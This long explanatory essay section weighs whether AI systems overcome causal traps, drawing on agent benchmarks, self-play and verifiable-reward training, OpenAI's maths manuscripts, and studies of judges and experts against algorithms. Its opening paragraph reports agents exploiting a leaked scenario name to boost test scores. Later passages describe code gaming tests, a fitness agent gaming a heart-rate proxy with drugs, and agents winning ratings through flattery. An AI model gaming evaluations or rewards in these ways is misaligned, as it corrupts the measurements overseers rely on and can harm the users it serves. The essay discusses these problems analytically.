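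A software leak in the experiment bears directly on Smith's argument because it let some agents read the internal name of their scenario. A DeepSeek V4 Pro agent saw that the name contained "env_shift" and inferred that conditions would change before the final flight. Picking up the name raised agents' survival by 18.5 points on average. The researchers treat this as cheating and closed the leak before collecting their main results. But random characters would not have helped these agents, so the models were using what the words meant. Even if they had only matched one verbal pattern to another, as Smith could reply, they learned something true about the simulated world by doing so.

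### Finding the fault in a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder test of how agents gather and use causal evidence. In its main task, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, has fallen. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and run up to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it either measures 400 units as they are or changes some controls on a fresh batch of 400.

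One invented greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day, which is too seldom and causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture both correlate with the yield, but only because all three vary with planting date. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Watering about 26 times a day raises the weekly yield from roughly 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

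To pass, a repair must recover at least 90% of the benefit of the best one:

share recovered = (result with the agent's repair − result with no repair) ÷ (result with the best repair − result with no repair)

In the greenhouse, the yield would have to reach about 1,005 grams. The agent must also identify a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlations, and state the direction in which each effective control works. Because the agent is told to provide these answers, they measure whether it can name the trap, while the repair measures whether it can act on it. The agent's choice of what to test comes closest to showing whether it notices the trap, since nobody tells it which trap the system contains.

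The table shows how often five of the 12 tested models got through each stage in their first run on 54 systems.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
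| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra both repaired and explained an average of 43% of the systems over three runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are fairly unstable, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems. Agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so most failures happened earlier. The weaker models often didn't test the right control by itself. The GPT-6 models usually did, but missed the right dose or a second control that the repair needed.

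A simple script repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53%. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and adjusts the dose of the best one or two. This is very close to what Smith means by data mining, and it would work equally well if every control had a random name. It succeeds because it follows the mining with experiments. That counts against his view that mined correlations are of little use without human wisdom, at least where experiments are easy to run. However, the script explained its repairs poorly.

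The script and the agents rarely or never repaired systems with two independent faults. GPT-6 Astra repaired 6% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and the script repaired none. Agents rarely recommended a remedy for both faults. They did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, a familiar situation in medicine.

ACED can't test all of Smith's argument. Its designers assigned causal roles at random, so neither an experienced gardener's knowledge nor an LLM's would help in the greenhouse. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, doctors caught the mistake because they knew something about asthma. Neither ACED nor CausalGame includes human players in its main results, so the AI systems' low scores don't show that people would do better.

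### When the question already points to the answer

The ACED researchers also gave 17 models a set of causal questions about invented datasets in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Agents could request data or run simulated experiments but had to answer within four turns. Some questions specified the relationship to examine, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of the models got at least 96% of these questions right with at least one version of the agent software. This task is close to naming a data trap when asked, although the agents still had to collect the data.

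Harder questions required the agent to find all the causes of an outcome, or to make a decision that met certain conditions. In one, the agent had to find a way to detect disorders earlier without causing more false alarms. The right answer, an expanded set of screening tests, raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left false alarms almost unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the harder questions right with the most elaborate agent software. Across all models, though, agents solved only about half of the tasks that required improving one thing without making another worse. Some failed because they ignored good evidence. When the researchers removed the turn limit from the most elaborate software, about a third of its unsuccessful runs had already produced strong evidence for the right answer.

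The benchmark itself contains a data trap that human expertise evidently didn't prevent. A standard Python tool for data analysis treats a category named "None" as a missing value. In 66 of the 70 worlds behind the harder questions, a variable had such a category, and the agents' data summaries left it out. The researchers disclose this and also acknowledge one question that nobody could answer correctly.

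### Two unpublished research questions

Simulated greenhouses have a known right answer, which real research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors then graded the work.

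The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

The agents lacked judgement about what would count as an answer. An agent can find out whether its code works by running it, but it has no similar way to check whether an experiment bears on the question or whether a result only appears to settle it. Someone has to judge that, and abandon an approach that isn't answering the question even if all the code runs. Models showed a similar weakness in ACED, where they did well when somebody had specified the comparison and much worse when they had to find it themselves. But two papers are a small sample, and scientists who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly.

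### Automating the check itself

If agents don't notice traps on their own, developers can build the search for traps into the software. Girshovitz and colleagues did this with ARA, a system for studies that use existing records, such as hospital data, instead of a randomised trial. One LLM agent proposes a study design and states its causal assumptions. Another looks for weaknesses and can approve the design only after at least two rounds of review. ARA then generates artificial data to test the analysis code before anyone runs it on the real records. One artificial dataset satisfies the assumptions, and up to three others deliberately violate them. The code should recover the known effect from the first dataset and raise a warning about the others.

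For the kidney-stone comparison, such a system might assume that stone size accounts for every important difference between the two groups of patients. It would create one set of artificial patients for whom this assumption holds, and another in which surgeons preferred the puncture for frail patients. If the code analysed the second set without giving a warning, an agent would have to fix the code.

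Girshovitz and colleagues tried ARA on 33 studies, each with a precise and a vague version of the question. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single analysis script for each question without any of these checks. The simple method once reported an effect that clearly pointed the wrong way and ARA never did, but that difference is too small to mean much. ARA's estimates were closer to the benchmark's on precise questions, with an average error of 30% compared with 39%, but the simple method was more accurate on vague ones. ARA failed to give a usable range for the effect in 24 of 66 runs, compared with 12 for the simple method. Some of ARA's failed runs had crashed, and in others it had withheld a causal conclusion because the data lacked something it needed. The simple method cost about 15 cents a run and ARA about $12.

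Refusing to give an estimate can be the right result, because a hospital is better off with no estimate than with a confident one that rests on a false assumption. But refusing only helps if the warnings are sound, and Girshovitz and colleagues say that experts must still review them.

People supplied the research question, a description of the data, a guide to research methods, and the rules for the review. The agents then proposed the assumptions for each study, using the guide and web searches. ARA can't establish that an assumption is true of the real patients. Its artificial data can show that the code would react if surgeons had taken frailty into account, but not whether they did. If the records don't mention frailty, somebody has to ask the surgeons. The tests also cover only the violations that an agent thought of.

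### A fixed limit or a shrinking gap?

Smith's argument implies that newer models should make the same kind of mistake as older ones, because none of them has a connection to the world. The next table compares models from the same developer. The CausalGame figures are survival rates. The ACED figures are the share of harder questions answered correctly, averaged over three versions of the agent software.

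| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| CausalGame | GPT-5.2: 57% | GPT-5.5: 67% |
| CausalGame | GLM-4.7: 58% | GLM-5.2: 68% |
| CausalGame | DeepSeek V3.2: 59% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 65% |
| CausalGame | Kimi K2.5: 58% | Kimi K2.6: 65% |
| CausalGame | Claude Opus 4.5: 68% | Claude Opus 4.7: 65% |
| CausalGame | MiniMax M2: 65% | MiniMax M2.7: 58% |
| CausalGame | Grok 4.1 Fast: 65% | Grok 4.20: 50% |
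| ACED | GPT-4o: 39% | GPT-6 Astra: 61% |
| ACED | Claude Opus 4.6: 75% | Claude Opus 5.5: 88% |
| ACED | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 89% |
| ACED | Llama 3.3 70B: 54% | Llama 4 Maverick: 65% |
| ACED | Qwen3.6-27B: 72% | Qwen3.8-27B: 76% |

GPT-4o, from May 2024, did no better with access to data than it had by guessing on a similar set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, scored 49% by guessing and 88% with data. The differences are larger on ACED's repair task, where Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, repaired nothing in its run, while GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, repaired about half of the systems. CausalGame's results are less clear. Three of the seven newer models did worse than their predecessors, though a few points either way could be noise, and it doesn't include the models from September 2026.

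This looks more like a gap that is shrinking unevenly than a fixed limit. Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the software around the model. In the standard ACED repair task, an agent receives only its latest result and its own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the whole history of its investigation raised its score for both repairing and explaining a system from 41% to 56%, without a new model or a better understanding of the world. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 13 points.

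Smith can still point to the systems with two independent faults, where the best model succeeded 6% of the time. An agent that fixes one real cause and stops when the output improves won't learn from its data that it missed the other, unless it checks how much of the loss the first repair accounted for.

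## Can a system learn without human data or human feedback?

All the models in those drone and greenhouse tests had first learned from human writing. Some programs that play board games have learned only by playing against themselves, without studying human games, and the best of them surpassed every human player. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose extending this kind of learning to health, education and science. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

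A system that could learn without human data or feedback would not need people to teach it. It might also rely on them less to check whether what it has learned is still valid, because a system that sees the results of its own actions can find out that a pattern has stopped working.

### From human games to self-play

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its developers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and became more likely to repeat moves that led to wins. Another network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position, and a search program used both networks to look ahead.

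AlphaGo Zero (2017) left out the human games. Its developers gave it the rules and a network with random connections, so it began by playing nonsense. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates which side will win.
2. A search program uses those numbers to explore about 1,600 continuations, which gives better move probabilities than the network's own.
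3. The program picks a move from the search results and does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the player then lost. The error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the algorithm adjusts the network's connections to reduce this error. No expert has to explain which move was bad. Over many games, positions that tend to lead to defeat get lower ratings, and the search starts to avoid them.

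After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In their essay, Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play.

A program that learns Go from practice games still relies on rules that people wrote, including the definition of winning. Those rules are all it needs, because nothing outside them affects the result. Its practice games work the same way as its matches, so there is no gap between training and use. A bank can't train a lending system this way, because it can't write down the rules that determine when borrowers lose their jobs.

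### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a system has no opponent to play against, but software can often check its work. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. The result of the check serves as the reward, so nobody has to rate the output.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such rewards in January 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a base model, an LLM that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

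advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries a question 16 times and gets it right four times, receiving a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four successful attempts. Its accuracy on a 2024 competition for American school students rose from about 16% to 71%.

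If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and in this case that ability came from text written by people. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the next version, R1, to imitate some readable examples before the trial and error began.

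AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the checker. In 2024, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, it contributed to a result at silver-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

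Most checkers are less strict than Lean. One that looks only at the final number accepts lucky guesses, and code can pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases. Such mistakes matter most on hard questions. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers right, the checker also accepts 40 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets only 10 right, the checker also accepts about 50 wrong ones, so 83% are wrong. Training on those accepted answers would mostly teach the model to make mistakes that the checker misses.

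### Paying people, or training on a model's own output

Long proofs in ordinary language seemed to need human graders. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad problems that "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. A month later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on such problems. Three former medallists graded its final answers. OpenAI attributed the result to general reinforcement learning but didn't disclose how it had rewarded proofs during training.

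AI companies rarely publish what they spend on human work. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which recruits people to write and grade training material, earned more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. That September, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as simulated office software with tasks and automatic tests. These reports suggest that automatic rewards shift some of the human work from grading answers to building the tasks and tests.

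Another way to save human labour is to train models on text that other models have produced, but mistakes and omissions can build up. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose rare cases first and eventually produce nonsense. Keeping some of the original human data reduced the damage considerably. Rare cases are often the ones that matter in medicine, so a hospital should worry about losing them even if the average answer looks fine.

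Checking model-generated data makes a large difference. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs are also model-generated, but the checker supplied information that the model didn't have about which attempts were valid. Sutton is still sceptical of artificial data in general. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, called it "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations through experience.

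### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure, though people edited at least one important write-up for readability.

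About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

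Smith's warning about searching many patterns applies to the unchecked results. A model that attempts 4,000 problems has thousands of chances to produce a wrong proof that looks right. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a Lean proof, because Lean checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the unverified proofs.

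Lean checks only the statement that a person or model has written in its language, not whether that statement matches the claim in the paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

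A valid proof also doesn't have to be new or important. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released ten results in August, all fully checked in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

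The release is strong evidence that a system can go beyond what people already know, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that a system can learn without people, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the company trained the model. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the more specialised problems itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reported that OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this.

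### Rewards from consequences

Few decisions can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. When developers want an LLM to give good health advice, they usually ask people to rate its answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. Silver and Sutton call this human *prejudgement*, because the rater assesses the advice before anybody has followed it. They argue that it limits performance, because a model can't learn a strategy that the raters don't appreciate.

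In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake, and DeepMind estimated that a human would have played it about once in 10,000 times. The move turned out to be very strong. Experts scoring individual moves would probably have given it a low score, and a program trained on their scores would have learned to avoid it.

The ceiling is higher than it may sound, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare diagnosis may see at once that it explains all the symptoms. But the ceiling matters most when the better option looks wrong to experts, which is where the hope for superhuman decisions is greatest.

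Silver and Sutton want to replace prejudgement with *grounded rewards*, training signals measured from the consequences of an action. A science agent could learn from the measured strength of a new material, and a language tutor from its student's exam results. People may still provide the measurement. A person's report that a cake they ate was tasty is a grounded reward, but an expert's opinion of the recipe is not.

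A single measured signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent tries to maximise a reward built from measured signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes which signals count towards that reward and by how much. They hope that a small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

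In their example, a user asks for help to get fitter, and the reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the agent at first earns one point for each beat per minute taken off the resting heart rate, two points for each extra hour of sleep and one point for every 1,000 extra daily steps. After a bad rating from the user, the system raises the value of each extra hour of sleep to ten points.

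| Advice | Fall in heart rate | Change in sleep | Extra steps | Score at first | Score after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard daily runs | 9 | −0.5 hours | 4,000 | 12 | 8 |
| Walks and an earlier bedtime | 3 | +0.5 hours | 2,000 | 6 | 10 |
| A drug that slows the heart | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The agent first recommends the runs. After the user sleeps badly and complains, the new weights rank the walks above the runs. The scheme corrects the mistake without needing an expert to design the exercise plan.

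The last row shows what can go wrong. Resting heart rate is a proxy for fitness because exercise strengthens the heart, and a stronger heart needs fewer beats. Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the pulse without improving fitness. If the agent may suggest them, they get the highest score. A slow pulse can also be a symptom of heart disease or severe undernourishment. As with the bank's charged phones, directly changing a signal that predicts a good result may not produce that result.

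A user who noticed the trick could complain again, and the system could add a penalty for drugs. This works for harm that the user can feel and connect with the advice, such as tiredness. It fails for a treatment that is pleasant now and damages the kidneys over ten years. The agent could also earn better ratings through flattery. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their scheme can't guarantee that the reward matches what people want, but they think people could correct a bad reward step by step. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, accepts that powerful systems of this kind may come but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them care about human welfare.

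### What people still supply

| System | Human examples | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | About 30 million positions from human games | Rules and goal of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | None | Rules and goal of each game |
| AlphaProof | A model trained on human text, and about 100,000 formal proofs | Problems and the proof checker |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A base model trained on human text | Questions with known answers, and a program to compare them |
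| Proposed fitness agent | Not specified | The user's goal and ratings, the available signals, and the devices that measure them |

In every case people also chose the learning algorithm and paid for the computers. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero come closest to learning without people, but they work in the narrowest settings. The systems that handle a wider range of problems learn from human text, which gives them a starting point good enough for trial and error to succeed.

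Silver is now trying to do without that text. He left DeepMind in January 2026 and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-learning systems to a renewable source. The company has not yet released a product or published results that would test the idea.

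Human text may also remain useful in the long term. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, barisdeniz objects that Silver and Sutton's account omits learning from other people through language, which is one of the main ways people learn. A medical student can read that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, while a system that began with no human knowledge might have to learn it from what happens to patients.

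### Why high-stakes decisions suit trial and error badly

Medicine, lending and justice are far less suited to learning by trial and error than Go, where a program can lose a million games without hurting anyone and gets the result of each game within minutes.

Serious outcomes are often rare, so a system learns very little from each decision. Suppose 1% of patients die under the usual treatment for an illness and 0.8% under an alternative. A trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group, or 70,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. AlphaGo Zero played about 70,000 games in roughly an hour. Some decisions have no relevant outcomes to learn from. For example, there have been no real nuclear missile attacks from which a warning system could learn.

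Delay is a problem even where outcomes are common. The bank in the first section needs three years to complete a repayment record. If its model must see the results of one lending policy before it can improve the next, 20 rounds of learning will take 60 years. A faster signal is usually a proxy for the outcome. The bank could reward the model for payment in the first three months, but a borrower can make those payments and still lose the house in year two.

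Some outcomes never become known. If a court convicts an innocent person, there may be no later event that reveals the mistake. Successful appeals are a poor measure of wrongful convictions, because they also depend on who has money and a good lawyer. There would therefore be no reliable way to reward a system for correct verdicts.

The most serious difficulty is exploration. Reinforcement learning has to try actions that currently look worse, in case they turn out to be better. When the actions are medical treatments, the system can't undo the harm by starting again, as it could in a board game. Suppose a system treats a million patients and explores with 5% of them. If its exploratory treatments raise the risk of death by one percentage point on average, they cause 500 additional deaths.

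Medical researchers run randomised trials on people when they don't know which treatment is better, and they ask for consent and stop early if one group does badly. An AI agent could propose such trials and learn from experience in this way, but people would set the pace and the limits. Silver and Sutton recognise that real-world trials take time, and count this as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement.

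They also concede that agents acting by themselves over long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. They answer that such agents could notice human distress and adapt. That may be good enough for a tutor or a fitness coach, but a system used in surgery could harm the patient before it adapts.

### Practising in simulations and learning from records

A system can make its mistakes in a simulation instead of the real world, and this has worked outside board games. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, varying the simulated friction, sizes and weights so widely that the real world was like one more variation. The physical hand solved the cube about 60% of the time when the scramble was moderate and 20% when it was as hard as possible, which was impressive for a task where failure does no harm.

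A simulated patient is harder to build than a simulated cube. Programmers can only include the mechanisms they know about, and an agent that practises millions of times will find any treatment that works only because of a programming error. Randomising the simulation's details helps if the real patient falls within the simulated range, but not if the treatment has a side effect that nobody thought to include. Even Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents failed to move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real problems. A simulator can teach a system to handle known dangers, as it usefully does for pilots, but someone still has to check the simulator against reality.

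The other option is to learn from decisions that people have already made. Hospitals have millions of records of treatments and their results, so a system could study those without experimenting on anybody. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, an analyst can give more weight to the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends:

weight = probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment ÷ probability that the doctors chose it

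If doctors gave a drug to 10% of similar patients and the new policy always gives it, each treated patient counts ten times in the estimate and the rest count zero. With 5,000 records, the estimate rests on about 500 people. If doctors gave the drug to one patient in 1,000, it rests on five. If they never gave it, the records contain no evidence about the policy.

When treatment involves a series of decisions, far fewer records match the new policy. Suppose a patient in intensive care needs ten decisions in a row, and doctors agree with the policy half the time. Only one patient in 1,024 will have received the whole recommended series, so the records of 10,000 patients would include about ten matches. The more a policy differs from what doctors already do, the fewer records there are to evaluate it, so this method is weakest for the surprising strategies that Silver and Sutton hope to discover.

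The weights are also wrong if the doctors acted on something the records don't contain, such as a patient's frailty. More detailed records would help with that, but not with treatments the doctors avoided.

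## Do people improve on the machine's decisions?

Learning by trial and error is too dangerous for most high-stakes decisions, so organisations usually have a system advise a person, or have a person check the system's decisions. This helps only if people correct more mistakes than they add. Psychologists tested experts against simple formulas long before anyone trained a neural network on medical records, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

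### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well trained people and statistical rules predict what people will do. He limited the comparison to cases with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and gave the expert and the rule the same information. The expert weighs it informally, while the rule combines it by fixed arithmetic based on how past cases turned out. Meehl concluded that the rule would almost never do worse than the expert.

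*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

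Burgess also compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and Burgess's rule was right 86% of the time. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the rule was right 51% of the time. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", but the rule made a prediction for everyone.

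Many later studies had similar results. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons. The rule was clearly better in 63, by about five percentage points or more, and the expert was clearly better in 8. They did about equally well in the other 65. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the expert.

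Recht argues that statistical rules win such contests "almost by definition", because the contests are scored on average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will keep to their parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who predicts success for 70 of them, but can't tell which men will succeed, will on average correctly predict 49 successes and 9 failures, or 58 outcomes in all. He can beat the rule only if he knows something that isn't in the records, and Meehl's comparison excludes such knowledge. Recht's argument also assumes that the future resembles the past, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

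Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few relevant studies, but in those the rules were rarely better than doctors. Rules that missed fewer illnesses generally also flagged more people as possibly ill. The doctors may have done relatively well because examining the patients gave them information that the rules left out.

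### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person can know something the formula leaves out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg will rightly predict he'll stay at home. But Meehl thought the only way to find out whether people are good at spotting such exceptions was to count how often their corrections were right.

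The count matters because people may see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula makes this prediction for 1,000 professors and gets 900 right. Ten of the professors have a broken leg, and a supervisor who reverses only those ten predictions raises the total to 910. If he also reverses 50 others because the professors looked tired, he gets 5 of them right, whereas the formula would have gotten 45 right. The total falls to 870, which is worse than the formula alone, even though he noticed every broken leg. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, he should reverse a prediction only when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

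People can contribute more than hidden facts. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways a person and a model can differ. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and a banker may care about keeping a client as well as the risk of default. People may also notice that a model predicts the wrong thing. One hospital algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

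### Judges and bail

Judges who decide on bail see the defendant in court, so they should have plenty of chances to notice relevant facts that an algorithm lacks. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used New York City court records to train an algorithm to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss his court date if released, based on his age, charges and criminal record.

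The test had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing judges who hear similar cases but differ in strictness. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80. The records show how all 90 behaved, so the researchers can let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest of the 90 to jail, count how many of the remaining 80 missed court, and compare that with the number among the 80 whom the strict judges released. The algorithm chose considerably better than the strict judges.

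This comparison covers only defendants whom lenient judges released. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates, in this study) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The study reported that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The gains would be smaller if judges had often jailed people for good reasons that the records don't mention.

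The judges made mistakes even in cases that were not close. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' usual decisions did better than they did, probably because it left out their inconsistency, like the rule that beat the psychiatrist by 70 to 58. What the judges saw in court seems to have made their decisions worse more often than it improved them.

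In practice, courts give judges a risk score and let them depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to striking events. So some people can recognize when the algorithm is missing something important, but if a court lets every judge override it, most of the overrides won't improve on its decisions.

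### People and AI together

These results may be specific to courts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to spotting fake hotel reviews.

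People with AI did clearly better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual results. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
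|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for the future of human review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same setup for several tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine. If so, human review works best with mediocre systems and starts to make decisions worse as the systems become better than their reviewers.

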